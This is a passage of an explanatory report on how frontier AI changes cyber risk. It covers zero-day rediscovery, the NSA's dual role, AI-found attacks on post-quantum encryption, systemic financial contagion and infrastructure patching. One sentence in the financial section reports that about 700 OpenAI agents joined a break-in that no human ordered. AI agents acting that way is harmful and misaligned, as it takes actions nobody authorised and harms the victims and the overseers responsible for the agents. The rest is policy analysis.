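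Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often someone else finds the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, estimates that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stock of zero-days in a year. The estimate is based on how many of more than 200 zero-days, collected by a private group of exploit developers over 14 years, had since become public. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, estimates that between 15% and 20% of flaws are reported by a second person within a year. It draws on records of more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Firefox and Chrome, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL.

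The studies counted different things. RAND studied flaws from professionals who wanted them to last, so the flaws were probably harder to find than average. RAND also saw a rediscovery only when somebody made it public, so it missed any that a second spy agency made and kept secret. Its figure is therefore probably too low. Herr and colleagues studied popular products that many people search with similar tools, often for a reward, so some of the duplicates were probably easy to find and not flaws an intelligence service would have relied on. The rate for a government's secret stock may well lie between the two estimates, though neither team could examine such a stock.

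The difference matters a great deal over time. Suppose a state holds 100 secret flaws and other people find a constant share of the remaining ones each year:

| Share found by others each year | Still exclusive after one year | After three years | Time until half are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (close to RAND's estimate) | 94 | 83 | about 11 years |
| 20% (the top of the range in *Taking Stock*) | 80 | 51 | about 3 years |
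| 50% (an assumption, for comparison) | 50 | 12 or 13 | 1 year |

If the chance that someone else will find a secret flaw within a year is 6%, an agency can treat the flaw as a lasting asset. At 50%, the agency is as likely as not to lose exclusive knowledge of the flaw each year, and it usually won't know when that has happened. If an attack by a rediscoverer would do the country an amount of harm H, the expected harm from keeping the flaw secret for a year is up to 0.06 × H at the lower rate and 0.5 × H at the higher one. The flaw would therefore have to be about eight times as valuable to justify keeping it secret at the higher rate.

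### Do capable models raise the rate?

Both studies predate AI models that can search code by themselves. Such models could raise the rate because they make searches cheap and because two people who use the same model on the same program will tend to look in the same places. Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw in one run out of about a thousand. If each run has a one in a thousand chance, a second party that pays for another thousand runs, at less than $20,000, has a 63% chance of finding the same flaw, since 1 − 0.999^1000 is about 0.63. With a hundred runs, for about $2,000, the chance is just under 10%. A single success is too little to estimate the odds reliably, but it suggests that a flaw can remain hidden for decades and then become findable by anyone with a modest budget and the right model.

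A restricted release slows this down, but the delay may be short. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reports that the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) expect such hacking skills to become broadly available within the year, despite the companies' restrictions. The head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate signed the agencies' statement, which cites no secret evidence. Their forecast is consistent with the UK AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks. If an agency uses a new frontier model to find a flaw and keeps it secret, people with open-weight models may be able to find the same flaw before the equities board's yearly review.

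The rate of rediscovery may not rise equally for all flaws. The best results so far concern memory errors, while a state's stock may include logic errors or flaws in equipment whose code outsiders can't get. One model's search can also miss flaws that a later model finds. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws in Firefox that earlier AI testing had missed. And not every rediscovery leads to an attack. A maintainer who finds the flaw will patch it, which costs the state its tool but makes its citizens safer.

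Either kind of rediscovery makes a flaw less worth keeping secret. A state with good models can also replace a disclosed flaw faster, so it loses less by disclosing. The case for hoarding therefore seems weaker for flaws that models can find. It may become stronger for the few they cannot find, because those would be among the last ways into well-maintained systems. This is all inference from how the models search, and a new count of duplicate reports, like the one in *Taking Stock* but for searches with frontier models, would test it.

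### When one agency attacks and defends

An agency that can use a powerful model before its release could find software flaws before anyone else. The NSA, which takes part in the government's testing of frontier models, is responsible for both defence and spying, so it has reason to report such flaws to the software's makers but also to use them first. A company that shares a model so that the government can judge its dangers may therefore also be giving it to one of the world's most capable hacking organisations. The equities process should apply to the flaws that the agency finds, but the NSA runs its secretariat, and the exemption for partner agreements could exclude flaws found under a confidential arrangement with a developer.

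The conflict damaged trust in 2013. After the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, cryptographers suspected that the agency had deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator in a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Encryption relies on random numbers, and anyone who can predict them can read the messages. NIST's director had outside advisers review how the institute makes standards. Their report, which NIST published, urged it to hire more cryptographers of its own and make the process more open.

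President Barack Obama also appointed a group to review the NSA's work. emptywheel's *The NSA Review Group's Non-Denial Denial on Encryption* quotes its recommendation that the government "fully support and not undermine efforts to create encryption standards" and not weaken commercial software. The group said it knew of no case in which the government had put users of such software at risk, but the blog distrusted this assurance because the group had no technical experts. The group also wanted to move the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency. Instead, the NSA merged its defensive and offensive branches in 2016, though it set up a cybersecurity directorate in 2019.

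Having one agency both attack and defend networks has advantages. People who break into foreign networks know what attackers look for, and the agency that had used EternalBlue also warned Microsoft about it. Britain has a similar arrangement, since its NCSC belongs to the intelligence agency GCHQ. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours of learning of them, often before a patch exists, and Western analysts suspect that its intelligence services see the reports. An American agency that keeps a flaw secret therefore can't assume that rivals will learn of it only through their own searches.

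### The warning about encryption

Encryption poses the same conflict in a more severe form. Methods such as RSA, which protects much of the internet, rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time with existing computers. A sufficiently large quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could solve the problem behind RSA. Nobody has built one yet, but an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and read it once it has the means, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Unlike a software patch, which protects a program's owner as soon as it is installed, new encryption does not protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

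In 2024, NIST published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Under US rules from June 2026, federal agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. They must move the rest of their systems by 2035.

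#### What Anthropic found

AI models began producing new attacks on ciphers in the same year. In July, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had improved the best known attack on HAWK in 60 hours, effectively halving the strength of its keys. HAWK is a proposed signature method that experts had examined for two years. The model also improved an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the standard cipher for stored and transmitted data. Neither result affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, judged the two results very different in quality, so they should not count as equal evidence of the model's skill.

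On 30 November Anthropic published four papers that an unreleased Claude model had helped produce. One described a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the algorithm is faster than earlier methods only for problems far larger than those in use. In an invented example, an old method takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^(100√n). The new method is faster only when n exceeds 10,000, and at n = 500 it takes about 2^2,236 steps, compared with 2^500 for the old one.

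The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 independent cryptographers, examined the papers and called the scale of the attack "galactic". Several members had seen the results beforehand. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the number of quantum operations is at least 302 digits long. Researchers quoted in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) said the necessary machine would need more atoms than the observable universe contains.

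The panel advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort. It also said to expect improvements to the attack. Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA fast. The other three papers raised its confidence in slower, unstructured lattices. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic's AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards* that nobody can check such an attack by running it, because the quantum computer it requires doesn't exist.

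Discoveries of this kind may not stay exclusive either. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) presents a quantum algorithm for a closely related problem, and its author discloses that GPT-5.6 Sol found the main result in a conversation in July. The algorithm needs more input data than anyone knows how to extract from the standard lattice problem, so it is not an attack on that problem. Still, one researcher using a chatbot produced work close to what a leading AI company found with an unreleased model.

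#### Two official statements

On 2 December the US government issued two statements that seemed to disagree. In the first, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director (which advises the president) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which helps protect civilian networks) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In its own statement, the NSA described "a significant threat" and told operators of national security systems, the government's classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026) reports that Reuters could not reconcile the two statements.

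The two statements can both be true. A threat that is not both immediate and widespread may still be immediate for a few systems, or become widespread in some years' time. The NSA also includes the existing worry about quantum computers in the significant threat. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argues in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the statements address different questions, since the NSA has to think about messages that must stay secret for decades. The joint statement is the relevant one for a bank wondering whether its payments are safe this week, but a ministry has reason to hurry if an adversary may be storing its cables.

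Neither statement names the affected systems or the companies. The warning concerned a separate discovery, not the lattice papers as many people had assumed, according to a US official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA's guidance fits that account. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that it leaves the lattice standards unchanged, which would be strange if they were the problem. The NSA tells operators to find and remove several methods that the government has not approved, including some commonly used to secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies, but does not claim that anyone has broken them. Where an upgrade is not yet possible, it allows larger versions of older methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that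 operators should isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix immediately.

Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, replied the same day that they "strongly support" the government's guidance, according to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026). Like the review panel, the NSA wants systems that let operators swap algorithms quickly. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) explains that this is hard because some equipment has its encryption built in for its whole working life, so replacing the algorithm means replacing the hardware.

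Withholding the details is defensible, because naming a weak algorithm before people can replace it would show attackers where to look, just as a patch shows them where a bug was. But an agency that wanted to use the weakness against foreign systems in the meantime would also have reason to stay silent, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart. The NSA's public call to upgrade quickly is some evidence that defence came first, since foreign governments can read it and upgrade too. The NSA also had little chance of keeping the discovery to itself, because the companies that made it already knew.

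Keeping a method for breaking encryption secret carries the risk that it will leak, as the EternalBlue exploit did. Intruders could steal the method from an AI company's computers as well as from the government's, and the risk grows with every organisation that knows of the weakness.

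## How could cyberattacks set off a financial crisis?

Most cyberattacks on banks hurt only the bank and its customers. In 2016 thieves used forged messages to move more than $100 million out of the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, but other banks' payments went on as usual. The South Korean bank hacks of autumn 2026 exposed customers' data, but the intruder reached only peripheral systems. Financial authorities worry more about systemic risk, the risk that trouble at some firms spreads until the financial system stops providing basic services, such as paying wages, settling trades and letting people withdraw savings.

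Security specialists sort incidents by whether they damage the confidentiality of data, the integrity of data or the availability of systems. A data leak exposes a bank to lawsuits and embarrassment, but the bank can still pay what it owes. If its computers are down or its records are wrong, it may be unable to pay, which causes problems for every firm expecting the money.

### Payments that cannot be sent

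Banks pay each other out of reserves, the money they keep in accounts at the central bank. In the United States, most large payments between banks go through Fedwire, a system run by the Federal Reserve that moved about $2.8 trillion on an average day in 2018. A Fedwire payment takes effect once the system receives the sender's instruction, even if the receiving bank's computers are down. A hacked bank that can't send payments may therefore keep receiving them all day. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) analyzes this case and calls such a bank a "liquidity black hole".

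Suppose four banks, A, B, C and D, each start the day with $50 million in reserves. On a normal day A pays $30 million to each of the other three and gets $30 million back from each, so everybody ends where they began. Then an attack stops A from sending anything:

| Reserves in $ million | At the start | After a normal day | After one day of the attack | After two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 50 | 50 | 140 | 200 |
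| Banks B, C and D, each | 50 | 50 | 20 | 0 |

On the second day B, C and D each owe A another $30 million but have only $20 million left, so they can't pay in full. The banks still hold $200 million between them, and nobody is poorer on paper, because A owes the others everything it failed to send. But they can't use what A owes them to pay anyone else. They are short of liquidity (cash they can use now), even if they are solvent (they own more than they owe). A solvent bank can still fail if it runs out of cash and nobody will lend to it.

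B, C and D can protect themselves by stopping payments to A. If they hear of the attack early enough, they keep their $50 million each and only A's customers have to wait. Early in an attack, though, banks may not know which of them has been hit or whether they are next. In a real network, B would also owe money to C and D. If it holds back those payments to be safe, C and D have the same reason to hold back theirs. Something like this happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which damaged buildings and communications in Manhattan's financial district. Banks had relied on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones, and that coordination broke down. The Fed lent banks about $45 billion the next day to help payments resume.

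### The New York Fed's estimate

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, all then economists at the New York Fed, simulated how far the damage would spread through the actual US system. They took every Fedwire payment of 2018 and replayed each day as if one of the five most active banks had received payments but sent none. All the other banks paid exactly as they had in reality. The simulation counted a bank as impaired if its reserves at the end of the day were more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days. (The standard deviation measures how much the balance normally varies.) If the standard deviation in the four-bank example were $10 million, the limit would be $30 million, and B, C and D would all count as impaired after a single day.

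On average the attack impaired 6% of the other banks, which held 38% of bank assets. The share of assets is much larger because the five most active banks send almost half of all payments, many of them to each other, so trouble at one large bank mostly spreads to other large banks. The estimate is somewhat sensitive to method. In the version of the study that Eisenbach and colleagues published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2022, the average share of assets fell to 31%.

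An "impaired" bank ends the day with unusually low reserves, but it has not failed and may not have missed a payment. The simulation overstates the damage by leaving out the Fed, which could lend to every impaired bank, and by assuming that the attacked bank can't send any payments by other means. Other assumptions make the result too low. The model covers only about half of Fedwire's participants, though these account for three quarters of the payments, and the attack lasts just one day. When Eisenbach and colleagues extended the attack, the average shortfall across the system grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth.

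"Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System" also models what happens if banks start to hoard cash. The share of impaired banks rises by only about 1%, because hoarding protects some banks while depriving others of cash. The effect on payments is larger, as banks could withhold more than 2.5 times a day's US GDP. At the 2018 level of about $56 billion per calendar day, that is roughly $140 billion, which is large compared with daily GDP but only 5% of what Fedwire moves in a day. Still, some of those payments would have been for house purchases or company payrolls.

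An attacker can choose which day to hit a bank, unlike a storm or a power cut, which strikes at random. Payments cluster around certain publicly known dates, and an attack on one of these does about 11% more damage than on an average day. An intruder who has learned from the target's records when it makes its largest payments could raise that to 25%. The damage is 63% above average on the worst days of the year, but an attacker could identify those days only by knowing the other banks' payments too. Eisenbach and colleagues examined timing again in a 2025 article.

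Protecting the five largest banks would not be enough. On 9% of the days studied, there was a group of small US banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, that would have impaired at least one of the largest institutions if they all failed to pay. The figure rises to 72% if the group can also include the US branches of foreign banks of that size. Attacking many small banks at once has so far required many skilled people, which is one reason it matters if attacks come to need fewer of them.

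The study estimates how far a successful attack would spread, but not how likely an attack is to succeed, so the 38% doesn't measure the overall risk.

### Services without a substitute

If one bank closes for a day, its customers can often use another. The firms that connect banks, which regulators call financial market infrastructures, are much harder to replace. They include payment systems, clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers so that neither has to trust the other, and settlement systems that record who owns which security.

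Some of these services reduce the cash their members need to settle payments. If bank A owes bank B $100 million and B owes A $95 million, a netting service lets A settle both debts by paying $5 million. If the service fails and the banks have to send each payment in full, they must move $195 million, 39 times as much. CHIPS, a private American payment system, nets dollar payments, and CLS nets currency trades. Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that if such services failed and banks moved their payments to Fedwire, the banks would on average have to process extra payments worth about three times their daily reserves.

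Two attacks in 2023 came close enough to this part of the system to worry regulators. The first hit ION, a company whose software brokers use to process trades in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat). On 31 January a ransomware group called LockBit locked part of ION's systems. About 40 of its clients lost the service, and some went back to working out their positions by hand. The US derivatives regulator had to postpone its weekly report on traders' positions for several weeks because brokers couldn't send it reliable data. But the exchanges and clearing houses kept running, and a US Treasury official said the attack posed no systemic risk.

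In November 2023, ransomware struck the New York brokerage arm of ICBC, a Chinese bank that is the world's largest by assets. The unit helped clients trade and finance US government bonds, and the attack cut it off from the systems that settle those trades. According to Bloomberg, the unit sent settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. Reuters reported that it temporarily owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, which settled its trades, and that its parent put in money to cover the debt. Security researchers suspected that the attackers got in through a flaw in Citrix networking equipment, for which a patch had been available for about a month.

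ICBC's unit was a fairly small broker, and the $9 billion it owed BNY Mellon was many times what it could have paid alone. It survived because its parent company was rich, and the bond market was barely affected because BNY Mellon could wait for its money. If several brokers of that kind had failed on the same day, BNY Mellon and the parent companies would have been much less able to cover the shortfall.

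### Shared suppliers

Several firms that depend on the same supplier could well fail on the same day. When Eisenbach and colleagues simulated an attack on a technology company that serves several large and medium-sized banks, banks holding an average of 60% of bank assets became impaired, compared with 38% when one of the five most active banks was lost. Finastra, which supplies payment services, had to disconnect its servers after an apparent ransomware attack in March 2020, and some customers lost access to payments.

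A shared supplier can make the financial system riskier without making any single bank less safe. Suppose ten banks each have a 2% chance of a serious outage in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that three or more banks have an outage in the same year is about 1 in 1,200. If all ten instead rely on one supplier with a 2% chance of failing, there is a 1 in 50 chance that all ten fail on the same day. Each bank's own risk is still 2%, so a manager who looks only at that number has no reason to object to the shared supplier, which may well be better at security than the bank.

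The largest demonstration so far came in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers in a few hours. The outage cost the 500 largest US companies more than $5 billion, according to estimates cited in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. CrowdStrike quickly told its customers how to recover, but an attacker who controlled the same update channel could have damaged the machines in ways that took much longer to repair.

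Supervisors don't have a complete map of these dependencies. DORA, an EU law on digital resilience, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. The ESRB notes that some firms are exempt and that the registers may miss the suppliers' own suppliers and widely used free, open-source components. Such components include OpenBSD and FFmpeg, in which Mythos Preview found decades-old flaws.

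### Corrupted records and runs

An attacker who changes a bank's records can do more lasting harm than one who shuts down its computers. After an outage, a bank with accurate records still knows what it owes. If an attacker has been altering balances for weeks, the bank has to work out when the changes began, which backups predate them, and which later transactions were real. Its counterparties have to check their own books against the results. Meanwhile, the bank can't safely pay anyone, because Fedwire payments are final and it may not recover money sent based on a false record.

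The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for the stability of the UK financial system, expects critical payments to go out by the end of the day they are due, even after a severe incident. In 2022 the Bank tested firms against a scenario in which bad data had entered a retail payment system. It found that a firm rushing to meet the deadline could spread the bad data, so missing the deadline may sometimes be better for stability.

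A bank run usually starts because people who withdraw early get their money and people who withdraw late may not, so even someone who only fears that others will run has a reason to withdraw. Eisenbach and colleagues observe that a cyberattack can weaken this incentive, because nobody can get their money out early if the bank can't make payments. But customers can still withdraw from the parts of the bank that work, and from other banks that they suspect have the same problem. They can also do so quickly. In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, without any cyberattack.

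There is little evidence of bank runs after real cyberattacks. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) found in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 that smaller US banks lost a modest share of their deposits after an attack, though the loss persisted for some time. The mildest of three scenarios in the ESRB's report extends that pattern. Criminals with AI tools attack small banks, lenders outside the banking system and cryptocurrency firms, one at a time. No single attack matters much, but customers slowly lose confidence and move their money to large banks, rating agencies downgrade the small ones, and their borrowing costs rise. The banking system would then be more concentrated when the next attack came.

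A shortage of cash and a loss of confidence can make each other worse. When a bank short of reserves sells bonds to raise cash, their price falls and other holders of those bonds look weaker. The IMF described this chain in May 2026, saying that extreme losses from a cyberattack "could trigger funding strains, raise solvency concerns, and disrupt broader markets" (quoted in The Star, *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system*, 2026). How far the damage spreads depends on how much investors have borrowed and how nervous they already are.

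### What AI changes in the authorities' account

Every route described so far was known before 2026. The ESRB called cyber risk systemic in 2020, the same year the New York Fed study appeared. The authorities argue that AI removes some of the conditions that kept cyberattacks from causing a crisis in these ways. According to the ESRB, the financial system's stability has relied on attacks "rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping", and on advanced, coordinated attacks being expensive.

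More frequent cyberattacks make overlapping outages much more likely. Suppose attackers cause five outages at important financial firms in a year, each on a day chosen at random from 250 working days. The chance that at least two fall on the same day is about 4%. If cheaper tools raise the number of outages to fifty, that chance rises above 99%, even if the attackers don't coordinate. The financial system would then almost certainly have to absorb two or more outages on the same day, even if it could have absorbed each one separately.

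Coordinated attacks would also become easier. Banks run much the same software, so a flaw in a widely used program exposes many of them at once, and an AI model that can write an exploit for it can also adapt that exploit to each bank. A bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes banks and payment systems as among the most heavily targeted and most densely interconnected parts of the economy, dependent on long chains of software and suppliers. The IMF staff note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) identifies the main concern for financial stability as the growing "blast radius" of a breach, meaning how much damage it can do and how quickly it can spread.

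Banks can't install a patch the moment it comes out, because a faulty patch can take down the payment system just as an attack can, and regulators require them to test changes first. Taking a few weeks to test used to be an acceptable risk, but the ESRB says that frontier models can turn a published patch into an exploit in less than a day. A bank must then choose between running software with a known flaw and patching without proper tests, which would cause some outages. The ESRB also expects so many serious flaws to be found that banks won't be able to rank them by urgency, as they do now to decide what to fix first.

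Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions. In a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, published on 31 August 2026, he wrote that frontier AI may be able "materially to alter the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". He singled out finance because the change could undermine confidence across the whole market, especially because so many firms depend on so few suppliers, as quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. Earlier in the year he had said that such models could "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to City AM's *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis*.

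The authorities have no evidence of their own about what the models can do. The ESRB relies on the developers' announcements and on the UK AISI's tests on an undefended simulated network, which are a poor guide to how the models would fare against banks that monitor their networks. It concedes that there is little data on how the models perform in the real world. It also explicitly attaches no likelihood to its most severe scenario, in which a hostile state disables payment and clearing systems while spreading false rumours. Because the authorities know well how the financial system is connected, their account is stronger on what a successful attack would do than on whether AI has made one likely.

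The ESRB sees a decisive advantage for attackers in the short to medium term, but like Anthropic's researchers, it expects defenders to gain more in the long run. The IMF blog post *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (7 May 2026) points out that AI can find flaws in financial software before the software is in use, when fixing them disrupts nobody.

### What supervisors have done

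On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve met the heads of large US banks to discuss the risks. The Treasury then asked Anthropic for access to the model so that it could look for flaws itself.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, thought this far too little. In a letter of 3 June, she told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the administration was weakening bank supervision just when banks needed more of it. She cited the Federal Reserve's plan to cut its supervision staff by 30% and the loss of almost a third of the workforce at CISA, the civilian cyber agency that scans banks' internet-facing systems for flaws at their request. She asked, among other things, whether the Treasury had assessed the effect of the CISA cuts and what it had done about attacks on banks' suppliers, and requested answers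 by 16 June.

Warren's most specific complaint was about a rule that two bank regulators proposed in October 2025. US examiners can act against a bank for an "unsafe or unsound" practice. The proposal would let them do so only if the practice is likely to cause material financial harm, whereas possible harm had been enough before. The regulators wanted examiners to focus on serious financial risks and spend less time on paperwork, and the proposal does mention cybersecurity as a risk that could meet the test. But the test suits cyber risk badly. A weakness with a 2% chance per year of closing a bank for a week is not "likely" to cause harm in the ordinary sense, yet it is the kind of weakness that would lead to a systemic event. Warren has long opposed the administration's bank policy and would presumably have objected without Mythos, and the number of examiners is only a rough guide to how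 secure banks are. But she has a point about the rule's wording, regardless of her politics.

Banks have an incentive to spend too little on security because each pays the full cost of its own defences, while other banks and their customers bear part of the loss if an attack disrupts it. The IMF cites this weak private incentive as one reason for governments to get involved. This suggests that supervisors should require more protection than banks would choose, especially from those whose failure would hurt others most.

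British authorities have mainly told firms what they expect of them. In May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms' conduct, issued a joint statement. It advised firms to use automated defences that can react as fast as an AI-driven attack, and to track weaknesses in suppliers and open-source software, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*. The FCA then reviewed how some firms were preparing and concluded that frontier models may expose weaknesses in firms' existing arrangements, according to Linklaters' *UK FCA tells firms to prepare for vulnerability wave*. Australian regulators issued a similar warning at the end of August, according to Pinsent Masons, and said that flaws which once took experts months to find may now take minutes.

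In his letter, Bailey advised banks and also asked governments to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment", which the FSB described as a priority. Central bankers rarely comment on when a technology company should release a product. The FSB has no power over AI developers and said only that it was looking at what it could do within its mandate. Bailey argued for international action because the risks "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). The ESRB worried more specifically that European banks could not count on access to the models that would help them defend themselves.

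Bailey mostly asked financial firms to be able to recover. He wants them to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines without trusting anything that was running before. This is the right preparation for corrupted records, where a quick restart could bring back the attacker's changes. American banks have worked on a related idea since 2015 through an industry scheme called Sheltered Harbor. Every night, each member stores a protected copy of its customers' account data in a standard format, separate from its own network. If the bank can't recover in time, customers can still get at their money through a restored platform. The copy protects basic account records, but it can't complete the trades and payments that were under way when the attack began.

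Central banks can respond to the other routes by lending to banks that are short of cash, and regulators can suspend the liquidity rules that an affected bank would otherwise break. Eisenbach and colleagues warn that these measures may not be enough when the problem is technical, because a loan doesn't help a bank that can't send the money on. They suggest a temporary bank holiday to give technicians time, and public backup facilities that could take over in core markets. An authority could also announce which banks an attack has not affected, so that others keep paying them. It would have to identify those banks within hours, but intruders in the financial sector have on average gone undetected for more than half a year.

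### Why has it not happened yet?

No cyberattack has yet caused a systemic financial crisis. The IMF reported this in April 2024, and it is still true, even after the attacks on South Korean banks. Banks have been among criminals' favourite targets for decades, and people have been warning of a digital collapse for nearly as long.

Cyberattacks have not yet caused a financial crisis, partly because few attackers have wanted one. Criminals need a working payment system to collect what they steal or extort. Most states capable of a serious attack hold foreign assets and trade with the countries they would target, so they would also harm themselves. States without such ties, such as North Korea, have preferred to steal. Losses have also been small relative to the financial system. The IMF estimated in 2024 that extreme losses from a cyber incident had more than quadrupled since 2017, but only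 to $2.5 billion, while each of the largest US banks has well over $100 billion in capital.

Public authorities have also dealt well with shortages of cash. In November 1985 a software fault, not an attack, stopped the Bank of New York from delivering government bonds to their buyers. Bonds kept arriving, and the Fed's system kept charging the bank for them. By the evening the bank was short more than $20 billion, a sum no private lender could have supplied overnight. The Fed lent it the money against the bonds, and engineers repaired the program. Darrell Duffie and Joshua Younger studied the modern equivalent in their 2019 paper *Cyber Runs*. They concluded that twelve large US institutions held enough safe, easily sold assets to survive even a fairly extreme run by their big institutional lenders, before any help from the Fed.

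Jon Danielsson, Morgane Fouché and Robert Macrae argued in 2016 that financial crises come from years of excessive risk-taking, and that an outage does not create bad loans. To cause a crisis, an attack would have to coincide with some other event that had already shaken confidence in the system and in the authorities. An attacker can't arrange such an event, and would need great luck or patience to exploit one.

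This argument is persuasive for short outages at single firms, which are all that anyone has experienced. It is less persuasive for a long outage or for corrupted records at a firm without a substitute, because central bank lending cannot restore the service. The historical record also comes from a time when a sophisticated attack took a skilled team months. As more people become able to mount one, a lack of motive offers less protection. It offers none against accidents, such as the break-in that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined in July 2026, which no human had ordered.

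Sceptics and the FSB's chair, Bailey, partly agree on timing. Bailey's letter warning about frontier AI also described markets as vulnerable to a disorderly correction, with weaknesses in government debt and private lending, high share prices, especially for companies connected with AI, and investors borrowing more to buy shares. An attack that the financial system would easily withstand in a calm year could do much more harm during such a correction, and an attacker who already has access can wait for one.

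## Why are power, water and hospital systems hard to protect?

Large banks employ many security specialists, and supervisors check their work. Many operators of other critical infrastructure have no such staff. James Lewis, a researcher who helped shape earlier US cyber policy, says that many local water utilities in one large state have about 12 employees, one of whom handles cybersecurity in his spare time (McKay, 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and more than nine in ten serve fewer than 10,000 people.

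Attackers can often get into a small utility without finding a new software flaw. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Anyone on the internet could reach the device, which apparently still had its maker's default password. Staff switched the pumps to manual operation, and the water kept flowing.

### Equipment that few people can repair

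Power stations and waterworks run on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that open valves, start pumps and trip circuit breakers. Owners often keep them for 20 years or more. Many older models carry out any command that arrives over the network, because their designers assumed that outsiders would not have access to it. A patch can't easily change this behavior because it is part of the device's basic design.

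Even when a patch exists, installing it often means restarting the controller, which stops whatever the controller runs. Many plants therefore wait for a planned shutdown, and a nuclear power station typically shuts down to refuel only every 18 to 24 months. Owners, like banks, should also test a patch first in case it causes an outage, but small operators rarely have spare equipment to test on. Operators who wait are weighing a certain interruption against a possible attack.

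Hospitals usually can't change the software in a scanner or an infusion pump, so they depend on the maker for a patch. Sometimes the company that wrote the code no longer exists. In 2019 the security company Armis announced 11 flaws in IPnet, networking software found in patient monitors, infusion pumps and industrial controllers. A Swedish company, Interpeak, had written IPnet and licensed it to several makers of operating systems before Wind River bought Interpeak in 2006. Wind River patched its own products, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that some manufacturers were still using IPnet under old licences, without support.

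Much of this equipment also contains open-source code that a few volunteers maintain. One example is Log4j, a free program that records what software does, which companies had built into thousands of products. When a severe flaw in it became public in December 2021, the volunteers issued several patches within weeks. Each manufacturer then had to patch its own products, and each user had to find out which of the products it used contained Log4j. A federal review board reported that one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on this flaw, about a year's work for 16 people.

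### How long flaws stay open

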